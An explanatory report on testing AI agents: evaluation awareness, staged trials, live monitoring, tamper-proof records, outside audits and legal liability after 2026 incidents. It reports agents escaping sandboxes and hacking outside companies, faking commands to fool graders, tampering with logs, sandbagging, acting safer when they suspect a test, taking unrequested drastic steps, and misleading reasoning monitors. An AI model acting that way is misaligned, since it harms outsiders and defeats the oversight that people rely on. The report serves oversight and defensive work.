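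This is fairly good news for someone buying a booking agent, because booking a train is the same task in a test as in use. If the request made the agent suspicious in a test, it would probably do so in real use too, so the test would still be a fair guide to how the agent behaves.

But the April result may not hold for current models. In September, Ahlqvist and colleagues, including researchers from AISI and Anthropic, measured how often a model judged a simulated run more realistic than a real one. A model that couldn't tell them apart would do so 50% of the time. With ordinary Petri, the rate was 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. The team then had the auditor write several versions of each message, revise them using the tested model's criticism, and send the most convincing one. This raised the rates to 26%, 7% and 6%. Even when the simulations started from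 the opening messages of real coding sessions, no single technique got Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%.

More realism also changed which faults appeared. GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic, unrequested steps in the cruder simulations, such as emailing a regulator, but rarely did so in the realistic ones. Sonnet 4.6 became more likely to go along with harmful requests when a plausible person made them during routine work. The second fault matters more to a buyer, since a fraudster who writes to a booking agent will probably pose as a colleague with an ordinary request.

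Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the agent does. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company's system card gives little or no estimate of whether those choices got better or worse. The complaint is fair, because without this information readers can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

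Other experiments suggest that models often look safer than they are when they are aware of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing this awareness increased a model's covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. Awareness can also lower skill scores, because some models deliberately do worse when they notice a capability test. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, calls this sandbagging.

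A simulated test can rank two products in the wrong order if one of them behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose agent A breaks the rules in 4% of the runs it believes are real and in none of the runs it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 90% of simulated runs, its measured rate is 0.4%. Agent B breaks the rules in 2% of runs whatever it believes, so its measured rate is 2%. A buyer comparing the measured rates would choose A, which breaks the rules twice as often as B in real use.

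### An illustration: two agents that book travel

This plan is an illustration, not official guidance. A public agency is comparing two AI agents that book staff travel and answer mail about it. It tests them with each substitute in order, much as *ForesightSafety-SAGE* proposes moving from a simulator to test versions of real applications and then to limited live work with human approval. An agent that fails a stage doesn't go on to the next.

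| Stage | What the agent can reach | Data | When to stop | Evidence needed to go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated services | Only the vendor's model | 40 invented situations, five runs each | The agent tries to reach anything outside the test | No such attempts, and a person has read every failed run |
| 2. Mock services and stored pages | Only the vendor's model | 200 past requests, with names replaced and the recorded bookings removed | As in stage 1, or a mock service gives inconsistent results | An acceptable success rate, and reports that match the booking database |
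| 3. Test accounts | Also the test versions of one booking service and one payment service; mail goes only to the trial team | 30 requests from invented travellers | A real charge, a real booking or a message to anyone else | The companies' records show only test bookings |
| 4. Live sites, reading only | Also five approved travel sites, through a relay that refuses forms | The same invented travellers | The agent tries to submit a form, open an account or get round the relay | Fares and times match those a staff member finds |
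| 5. Supervised live trial | A live mailbox, a booking account and a prepaid card, all behind human approval | 40 real trips per agent, for staff who volunteer | A consequential action happens without approval, or a wrong one gets past the reviewer | For a purchase: few rejected proposals, and no more than stage 2 suggested |

Stage 1 is for testing awkward cases. One invented email could come from a "colleague" who wants a refund sent to a new bank account. Another task could be to find a hotel under a price limit that no hotel meets, to see whether the agent reports the problem or breaks the limit. If a vendor runs its agent on its own servers, the vendor needs to connect the agent to the substitute services and confirm to the agency in writing that nothing else is connected.

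Stage 2 produces the main accuracy figures, but the agency may not be able to choose an agent from them alone. If agent A completes 88% of the 200 requests and agent B completes 84%, the margin of error on the difference is about seven percentage points, so B could be the better product. The agency could narrow the margin by comparing the agents request by request, since both received the same requests. It should also look at the kind of failure, because an agent that reports a booking it never made causes more trouble than one that reports it couldn't find a room.

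Stages 3 and 4 are short because they test the connections more than the agent. Most faults here will be mundane, such as a rejected postcode or a cookie notice that covers the page. The agency can fix these before a real traveller depends on the result.

In stage 5, the agency buys only refundable fares and limits the card to the cost of a few trips. The reviewer sees the full text of every email and the details of every payment before they go out. The agency should settle the trial's legal position before it starts, because a live trial may no longer count as only testing.

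The live trial is useful mainly as a check on the earlier stages. If the agent failed about 5% of requests in stage 2 and the reviewer rejects its plan for two or three of the 40 live trips, the mock services were probably realistic enough. If the reviewer rejects 12, the mock services left out something important. Forty trips can't prove that an agent is reliable, because even if nothing goes wrong, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 7%.

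The agency can also use the live transcripts to check whether the agents could have recognised the simulation. It shows a language model pairs of transcripts, one from stage 2 and one from stage 5, and asks which one in each pair is real. It should use the model behind each agent if the vendor allows it. If the model nearly always picks correctly, the agency should give little weight to good conduct in the simulated stages. It could then keep human approval for the first months of the contract and remove it one type of action at a time, starting with the actions that are easiest to undo.

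## How should test runs be watched, stopped and audited?

Isolation can fail without anyone noticing, so testers also need to watch each run, stop it if the agent leaves its scope, and keep records that the agent can't change. Before July 2026, the main testers only partly did this. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but usually only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI monitored agents' written reasoning, but mainly for the coding agents its staff used. AISI had no monitor built for its test.

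Reading a random sample of transcripts is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic eventually found seven runs that had reached real organisations. A tester with seven such runs would have about a 52% chance of seeing at least one if it read 10% of its transcripts, and about a 7% chance if it read 1%. Even if it saw one, the damage would already have been done.

### What a live monitor reads

A live monitor reads a test run as it happens and can block an action or end the run. Anthropic asks its outside evaluators to continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. The reasoning often reveals a plan before the agent acts on it. The network traffic shows what the environment is contacting, regardless of what the agent has written about it.

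The monitor also needs to compare this evidence with what the test allows. In a sealed test, a simple alarm on outgoing connections can be enough. A test that allows some internet use is harder to monitor, so Anthropic wants the monitor to be given the scope of the exercise. It can then look for attacks on machines outside that scope. Otherwise, it might flag every run of a hacking test, because hacking is the task.

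OpenAI now has monitors that check reasoning, tool calls and whole sequences of activity for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get round safeguards. Checking sequences matters because a single step, such as requesting a file from the package store, can look routine. The company aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It is also adding sensors on individual machines, alarms for unusual volumes of traffic, and tripwires, which are bait that an agent has no legitimate reason to touch. Tripwires should cause few false alarms, but they work only if the agent finds the bait.

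### When to block, stop or call someone

Anthropic uses a live classifier in its internal tests. If a model aggressively probes the test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before the harness carries it out, then ends the task and alerts a human.

OpenAI's system depends more on staff. The company aims to send a notification within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

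This is a good rule because it stops the run unless someone can justify continuing. In June, by contrast, OpenAI's on-call staff saw that agents were misusing the package store and let them carry on.

The July attack shows how much the rule could help. The alert that finally exposed it came at 12:03 on July 19. The agents read OpenAI's stored secrets at about 14:43, and OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37. If staff had been paged at once and had paused the runs 30 minutes later, they would have acted about two hours before the agents read the secrets. But the alert was about unusual account activity, and OpenAI linked it to ExploitGym only later. Staff can't pause a run quickly if they don't know which one is responsible, so OpenAI is building tools to halt tests by workload, agent or type of test.

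An agent can still do harm within half an hour. On July 11, the agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to their message board 26 minutes after first extracting secrets from its servers. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 put on PyPI was public for only about an hour, but 15 systems installed it. A monitor should therefore block any action that would reach an outsider before anyone investigates it. The 30-minute rule is better suited to ambiguous signs inside the test environment.

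Testers also need to decide how many runs to stop. AISI stopped all related evaluations after its alert and disabled internal access to its most capable models. That was sensible because agents can pass accounts and tools to each other, so other agents may keep using them after the suspicious run ends.

False alarms are the main drawback of strict rules. Suppose a tester launches 20,000 runs and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of them. Checking those 100 false alarms at 30 minutes each would take staff 50 hours, and they may start dismissing alerts too easily. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Giving the monitor a precise scope should reduce false alarms. If the monitor still ends a legitimate run, the tester should repeat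 the run instead of counting it as a failure.

### Would the new monitors have worked?

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The first breach was at 04:38 on July 11. By 04:38 on July 10, the agents had already had internet access for more than two days and had taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal. A page at that point could have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, but it would have come too late for Modal's customer. OpenAI also says the system would have caught the "initial relevant activity", so the page may have come much earlier, but it doesn't give a time.

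It also gives no false-alarm rate. A monitor set to flag almost anything would have caught the attack too, but staff might have ignored its alerts. METR did not check the claim when it investigated the incident, because the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the investigation's scope.

Anthropic tested several of its monitors on its own incidents and found that the new live blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour involved. The safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model on general release, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of the three.

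A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 one. The model kept writing that its environment was simulated, so the monitor judged that nobody was being harmed.

The live monitor probably did better because its task is easier. It looks for unexpected internet access, which Mythos 5 had whether or not it thought the internet was real. The other monitor looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness, so it has to judge whether the agent's actions could hurt anyone. A monitor can use an agent's reasoning as evidence of what the agent intends, but it should use network records to establish what the agent is connected to. Adding a second monitor that reads the same reasoning may not help much, since the same false explanation could mislead both.

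Past incidents are also a fairly easy test of a monitor, because its designers already know what those incidents looked like. Having a separate team try to defeat the monitor is more informative. AISI has a team that does this with the internal monitors of frontier AI companies, and it published early lessons in July.

### Records the agent can't alter

A transcript is only useful as evidence if the agent can't change it. OpenAI reports that its agents sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or logs, but that no observed attempt affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR, however, found clear evidence of faked commands or results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed (about 7%).

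These findings are hard to reconcile. METR read transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and guesses that a grader checking the agents' methods would have used the same kind of record. OpenAI's monitors may read a separate copy, but testers should plan for the problem METR found. The faked entries were small experiments and easy to spot, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated grader, not human investigators. But METR can't rule out having missed subtler changes.

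Some agents were able to tamper with the transcript because they had gained control of part of the system that ran their commands and returned the results. The false entries were already in the finished transcript, so locking it away would not have helped. The tester also needs a record from a system the agent doesn't control, such as a firewall outside the sandbox. If the firewall logged a connection at 14:05 and the transcript shows no command that could have made it, an investigator knows that the transcript is incomplete or false.

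That comparison depends on accurate times. The transcripts METR received had only approximate start and end times and none for individual actions. METR estimated those and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resetting a container erased recent entries. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator control of the package store. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the board, but can't rule it out.

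A tester can avoid most of these problems by sending each event to separate storage as it happens, with the exact time. The storage should accept new entries from the test but no changes or deletions. As well as the transcript, the tester should keep:

- the full prompt, the scope, and the versions of the model and harness
- network logs, and logs from every shared service the agent could reach
- a list of the credentials issued to each run
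- every alert, with who answered it, what they decided and when the run stopped

Testers should keep these records for a long time. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so it would have lost the evidence if it had deleted transcripts after 90 days. But transcripts can contain strangers' personal data, as some of Anthropic's did, so few people should have access to them.

### Searching old runs

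Anthropic's first search covered only the 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have got online. To save time, Anthropic relied on an AI agent for this search, and the search missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests models for dangerous abilities), many tests unrelated to hacking, training runs, and logs from helper agents that other agents had started. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

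The second search is much stronger evidence than the first, mainly because it didn't depend on Anthropic correctly guessing which tests had been online. But finding four known incidents doesn't prove the search would find an unknown one. Even a search that missed half of all such incidents would have about a 6% chance of finding all four, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Anthropic could measure the miss rate better by hiding a few dozen invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search found.

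The first stage could also miss a run whose transcript showed no signs of internet access, for example because the agent had faked the entries. Network logs would help here too, because a tester whose environments are supposed to be sealed can start with the logs and read the transcript of any run that made an outside connection. This takes less compute than having a model judge millions of transcripts, and the result doesn't depend on what the agent wrote.

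AISI is also auditing its past evaluations for behaviour like that in its July incident. It has released Transect, an open-source tool for testers with many transcripts to read. Transect helps them follow an agent's work, decide what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

### Outside investigators

An outside investigator can check whether a company has described its own incident fairly, but only on terms the company accepts. METR's investigation at OpenAI is the best documented example. OpenAI first invited METR for two days, starting on July 29. METR initially had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice and eventually supplied a much fuller set. Two days were not enough, since the extra visits substantially changed METR's understanding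 of the incident.

The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how far the security breach went, or whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate. It also did not cover the warning signs in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR's report therefore supports many of OpenAI's statements about the agents' behaviour, but not those about OpenAI's response.

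METR spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. It could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it directly, and it couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and METR can't rule out that the model misled the investigators.

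OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It allowed METR to publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR states that, apart from the redactions disclosed in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. The admission is useful because any investigator who needs a company's permission for access faces the same pressure.

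These terms vary widely across METR's other work. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review, though it made no redactions.

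METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but there were also more redactions. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

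A reviewer's right to disclose that redactions were made probably matters more than a company's promise to make few of them. Readers can discount a conclusion if they know most of its evidence is missing. If a company can veto a whole review, readers may never learn it existed.

Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI, and can be extended. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. Anthropic has published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can check part of its analysis. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review its incident too. METR does not appear to have published its findings on either organisation's incidents yet.

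In autumn 2026, both companies announced longer-term arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

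Embedded evaluators are already there when something goes wrong. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI ten days after the alert that exposed the attack, and by then the main model was unavailable. But an evaluator embedded at a developer doesn't automatically see a contractor's records, and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments built by a contractor.

### What a buyer can ask for

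Most buyers can't send in a team for six days, but they can ask whoever runs their test for the records such a team would need. Buyers should put this request in the contract before the test, because otherwise the provider may not keep the logs.

| Record | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|
| The full prompt and written scope | Whether the agent had clear limits |
| A list of every run, including abandoned ones, with dates and model versions | Whether the provider left out bad runs |
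| Network checks made before the runs, and logs of outgoing traffic | Whether a sealed test was really sealed |
| Transcripts with a time for each action, and a description of where they are stored | What the agent did, and whether it could have changed the record |
| A description of the live monitor, with its rates of missed violations and false alarms | Whether the monitor is likely to notice a problem |
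| The alert log, with each decision and the time the run stopped | Whether staff act on alerts |
| The method and results of any search of old runs | Whether "no incidents found" means much |
| The terms of any outside review, including scope, payment and redactions | How independent the review was |

A vendor may refuse to hand over every transcript because some can reveal confidential test questions or other customers' data. The buyer can instead choose runs at random from the full list and read those transcripts on the provider's premises. Reading 30 runs gives about a 79% chance of finding a fault that affects 5% of them, such as missing timestamps. For a fault that affects one run in 200, the chance is only about 14%. A sample is therefore a reasonable check on record keeping, but to look for rare incidents the buyer needs the traffic logs for all runs.

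The buyer can also ask for a drill. Without warning the staff on duty, the provider runs a harmless script inside the test environment that tries to contact an address the provider owns. The firewall should block the attempt, the monitor should raise an alert, and someone should stop the run. The provider then gives the buyer the log, which shows how long each step took.

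## Who answers in law when a test harms outsiders?

No court or regulator appears to have penalised anyone for the 2026 incidents yet. The European Commission is considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and California and a nonprofit have each sued OpenAI. But existing law fits the incidents badly, because EU legislators wrote the AI Act mainly for products that companies sell, and hacking laws generally require that a person meant to break in.

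### The European inquiries

In October, the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information. Both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

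On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported nothing further on December 6. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales.

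The companies may dispute the substance, and they could also argue that the Commission can't fine them for conduct before August 2, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The attack on Hugging Face and the incidents at Irregular happened before that date, although the duties on general-purpose models took effect a year before the powers did.

### Does the AI Act reach a test?

The companies' best argument is that the Act exempts testing before release and that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models a developer is still only researching. On this reading, OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release, was not a regulated model, regardless of what it did to Hugging Face. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation" and says experts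 haven't agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers over unreleased models.

The Commission disagrees. The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. These providers must assess and reduce those risks, including loss of control. The Commission told Soares that these duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement.

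The case against OpenAI is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol. The exemption for testing ends at release, and Sol was already on sale, so OpenAI owed the full duties on that model during the attack on Hugging Face. But only about 5% of the agents involved ran on Sol, and OpenAI could argue that the attack would have happened without them. The Commission could still find that OpenAI had failed to assess Sol's risks, though that finding would cover a small part of what went wrong.

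The research model is a harder case, because a model that never reaches the market may never have the lifecycle the Commission describes. If the research model came from the same main training run as one of OpenAI's products, the Commission could treat it as a version of that product. Otherwise the companies' reading seems stronger. For Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, the answer depends largely on whether each test came before or after the model's release.

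The Commission could also argue that the exemption never applied, because it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions and a live company server is a real-world setting. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which a hacking test usually isn't. Even if the Commission won this argument, it would still have to identify a duty that OpenAI had broken, and the conditions in Article 60 apply only to high-risk systems.

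A reporting failure may be easier to prove. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't file a report the Act required after its models escaped from a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The Commission's position implies that the reporting duty covers at least some tests.

The AI Office can also restrict or recall a model, but this achieves little if nobody can buy it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can say it has shut one model down and moved to another. He suggests checking whether companies keep the promises in the EU's AI Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cyber incidents.

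### Would US state laws have required a report?

*An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) claims that the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered a report under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. In California, whether a report is required depends on how the state's law, SB 53, defines a "critical safety incident". The table applies the four parts of that definition to the attack, using the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law.

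| Reportable incident under SB 53 | OpenAI's July incident |
|---|---|
| Someone gets at a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) without permission, and this results in death or injury | No: nobody died or got hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No: the agents did carry out a cyberattack without supervision, but the harm was far too small |
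| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | No: OpenAI lost control, but there was no injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last part has no injury threshold, but it excludes deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym measures hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. METR found faked commands or results in at least 96 transcripts, but the faking seems to have been aimed at the automated grader, which arguably isn't a control or a monitor. OpenAI could also deny that the faking made a catastrophe more likely.

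Bailey is therefore probably right about California, though this is less certain than it seemed in July, before METR published its findings. A report might not have revealed much anyway. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI's deadline would have fallen in early August, about two weeks after the company disclosed the incident publicly. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

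Bailey is right about Illinois for the simpler reason that the state's law does not take effect until January 1, 2027, and many of its duties start a year later, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's law also takes effect at the start of 2027.

Even if both laws had been in force, the result would probably have been the same as in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's core requirements as substantially the same as those in California and New York, and New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main difference is how quickly developers must report incidents. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident occurred (Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor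 Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*). In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)).

Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 has no general exemption for testing. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. A developer that doesn't follow its plan during a test could break the law even if the test produces no reportable incident. But giving a model to an outside evaluator doesn't count as deploying it, so the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report first. The evaluator has no reporting duty unless it has trained a frontier model.

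### Intent when no person chose the target

The main US federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Some offences require only that the person was reckless about the damage, or that damage occurred, but the access must still be intentional. OpenAI's staff intended their agents to hack practice targets, which isn't the same as intending them to hack Hugging Face.

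A US company can be criminally liable for what its employees do at work, because courts attribute their intent to the company. No court appears to have attributed an AI agent's intent to a company. An agent's written reasoning may show that it recognised a company as real, as Opus 4.7's did, but a prosecutor would still need to show that a person had the required intent.

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence only if they intend to gain access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. The intent doesn't have to be directed at any particular computer, so a tester can't escape liability just because nobody chose the target. But a tester who believes that every machine the agent can reach belongs to the exercise doesn't know that the access is unauthorised, and so doesn't commit this offence. The Act's separate offence of recklessly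 impairing a computer also requires the person to know that what they are doing is unauthorised.

A tester's knowledge can change during a test. On June 27, OpenAI's staff saw that agents were misusing the package store to reach other systems, but let the run continue. That makes the company look careless, but it is weak evidence that anyone knew the agents would attack outsiders. A tester who sees an agent inside an outsider's server and lets it continue would be in a much worse legal position.

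Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, is testing some of these questions in a civil suit it filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's own hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission causes access to a computer (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It also argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). It wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

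LASST relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". This removes an obvious excuse, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The argument about autonomy seems sound, but LASST may well lose because it isn't the victim.

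### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided the problem of intent to hack by suing OpenAI on November 16 on claims that it created a public nuisance and misled the public about how safely it ran its tests. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

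The state has good evidence for this. OpenAI's agents had been using the message board since May, and the company restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of the package store. OpenAI also told the attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but the number is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as losing control.

The state may be wrong about how OpenAI learned of the attack. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI heard from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company found out from an alert on its own network. The difference matters because the state is suing partly over OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI's version isn't very flattering either, since the alert came eleven days after the agents got online.

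California is seeking an injunction, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. It would be $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, or $44 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face. An injunction could matter more to OpenAI than either sum if it limited how the company runs tests.

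OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory faces. Other laboratories did have similar incidents, but that isn't much of a defence to a claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Separately, a coalition of 15 states has demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

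### Developer, evaluator and buyer

The companies that agents broke into could sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent. They would have to show that the tester owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused their loss. The publicity since July makes it harder for a tester to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an attack. But US and British courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers, and the cost of investigating a break-in may count as such a loss.

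When an evaluator runs the test, a victim could have a claim against both the evaluator and the model's developer. For example, Irregular left the connection open, and Anthropic told the models they were offline. The companies can agree in a contract how to share the cost, but the contract can't take away the rights of a victim who never signed it.

The contract should assign each duty to the party that can perform it. The evaluator can check the network before each run and keep its logs. The developer can describe what the model has done in earlier tests and which safeguards are missing. Either company should be able to stop a run without the other's agreement. The contract should also say who pays if the environment turns out to be connected, because in Irregular's case the companies have given different accounts of what they agreed.

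A buyer takes on more responsibility when it connects an agent to its own accounts. If the agent sends a stranger a false invoice from the buyer's mailbox, the stranger will probably complain to the buyer. The buyer can ask the vendor to cover losses caused by a fault in the agent or in a sandbox the vendor runs, but will usually have to accept responsibility for the permissions it granted.

Outsiders harmed in these incidents are unlikely to be compensated under product liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, but only products released after December 9, 2026, and it compensates individuals, not companies. Gori points out that a manufacturer can also argue that the product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Courts would then have to decide whether it is enough that the developer didn't want the agent to escape, or whether they should examine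 what the developer did to prevent the escape.

### Telling the victims

Victims can't bring a claim if they don't know what happened. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes that the testers held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an unrelated event prompted them to. Data breach laws don't solve this, because they generally put the duty to notify on the organisation whose data leaked, and in Anthropic's incidents at least some of those organisations had noticed nothing.

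Lowenstein Sandler suggests asking whether contracts with model providers, evaluators and sandbox platforms require notice of an incident that starts in a vendor's environment and reaches the customer's. Such a requirement would help a company that buys from the tester, but not the owner of a small website that shares its name with a fictional company, so only legislation could give every victim a right to be told.

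In the meantime, a developer and its evaluator can agree to report an incident to each other within a day and to any identifiable victim within three. The first message could describe when the agent got in, which credentials it used and what it read or changed, so that the victim can fix the vulnerability. Three days seems achievable, since Anthropic had found three incidents by July 24 and began notifying organisations on July 27.

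### A government tester

AISI's legal position differs from a company's. It has no reporting duties under SB 53 because it has not trained a frontier model, and it isn't selling a product in the EU. It is part of a British government department, so people can sue the government under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 for negligence by its staff. But AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from its July incident, so there may be little to claim. Prosecutors can't normally charge the Crown with a crime, although they can charge individual civil servants.

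AISI therefore answers mainly to ministers and Parliament. It called its case "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action" and briefed the authorities, including the NCSC, later on the day it was detected, according to Pinsent Masons. That response was good but largely voluntary. A government tester should have a standing duty to report to a body outside its own department, particularly when it also advises companies on safe testing.

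### Three possible reforms

Legislators could end the testing exemption as soon as an agent gets live access to outside systems. The law would then apply when the risk to strangers begins. But this would work badly for accidental connections, because a tester who thinks an environment is sealed doesn't know that the exemption has ended. It could also be disproportionate, since a wrong firewall setting might subject an unfinished prototype to rules for finished products. Some testers would stop running realistic tests or move them to another country.

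Another option is to keep the exemption but make it depend on containment. A tester might have to check the network before each run, monitor outgoing traffic and have someone ready to stop the agent. Conditions could be stricter if the agent has internet access. This would give testers a reason to take precautions. The cost for a closed test would be modest, because a virtual machine and a firewall are cheap.

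Such conditions are weak because a tester can meet them on paper. OpenAI had validated its sandbox, and the agents still got out. Detailed technical rules would also become outdated quickly, as container security did within months. Requiring evidence that the controls work, such as a failed attempt to reach an outside address, would be better than listing approved products. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, prefers clearer rules and dissuasive fines to a ban on research.

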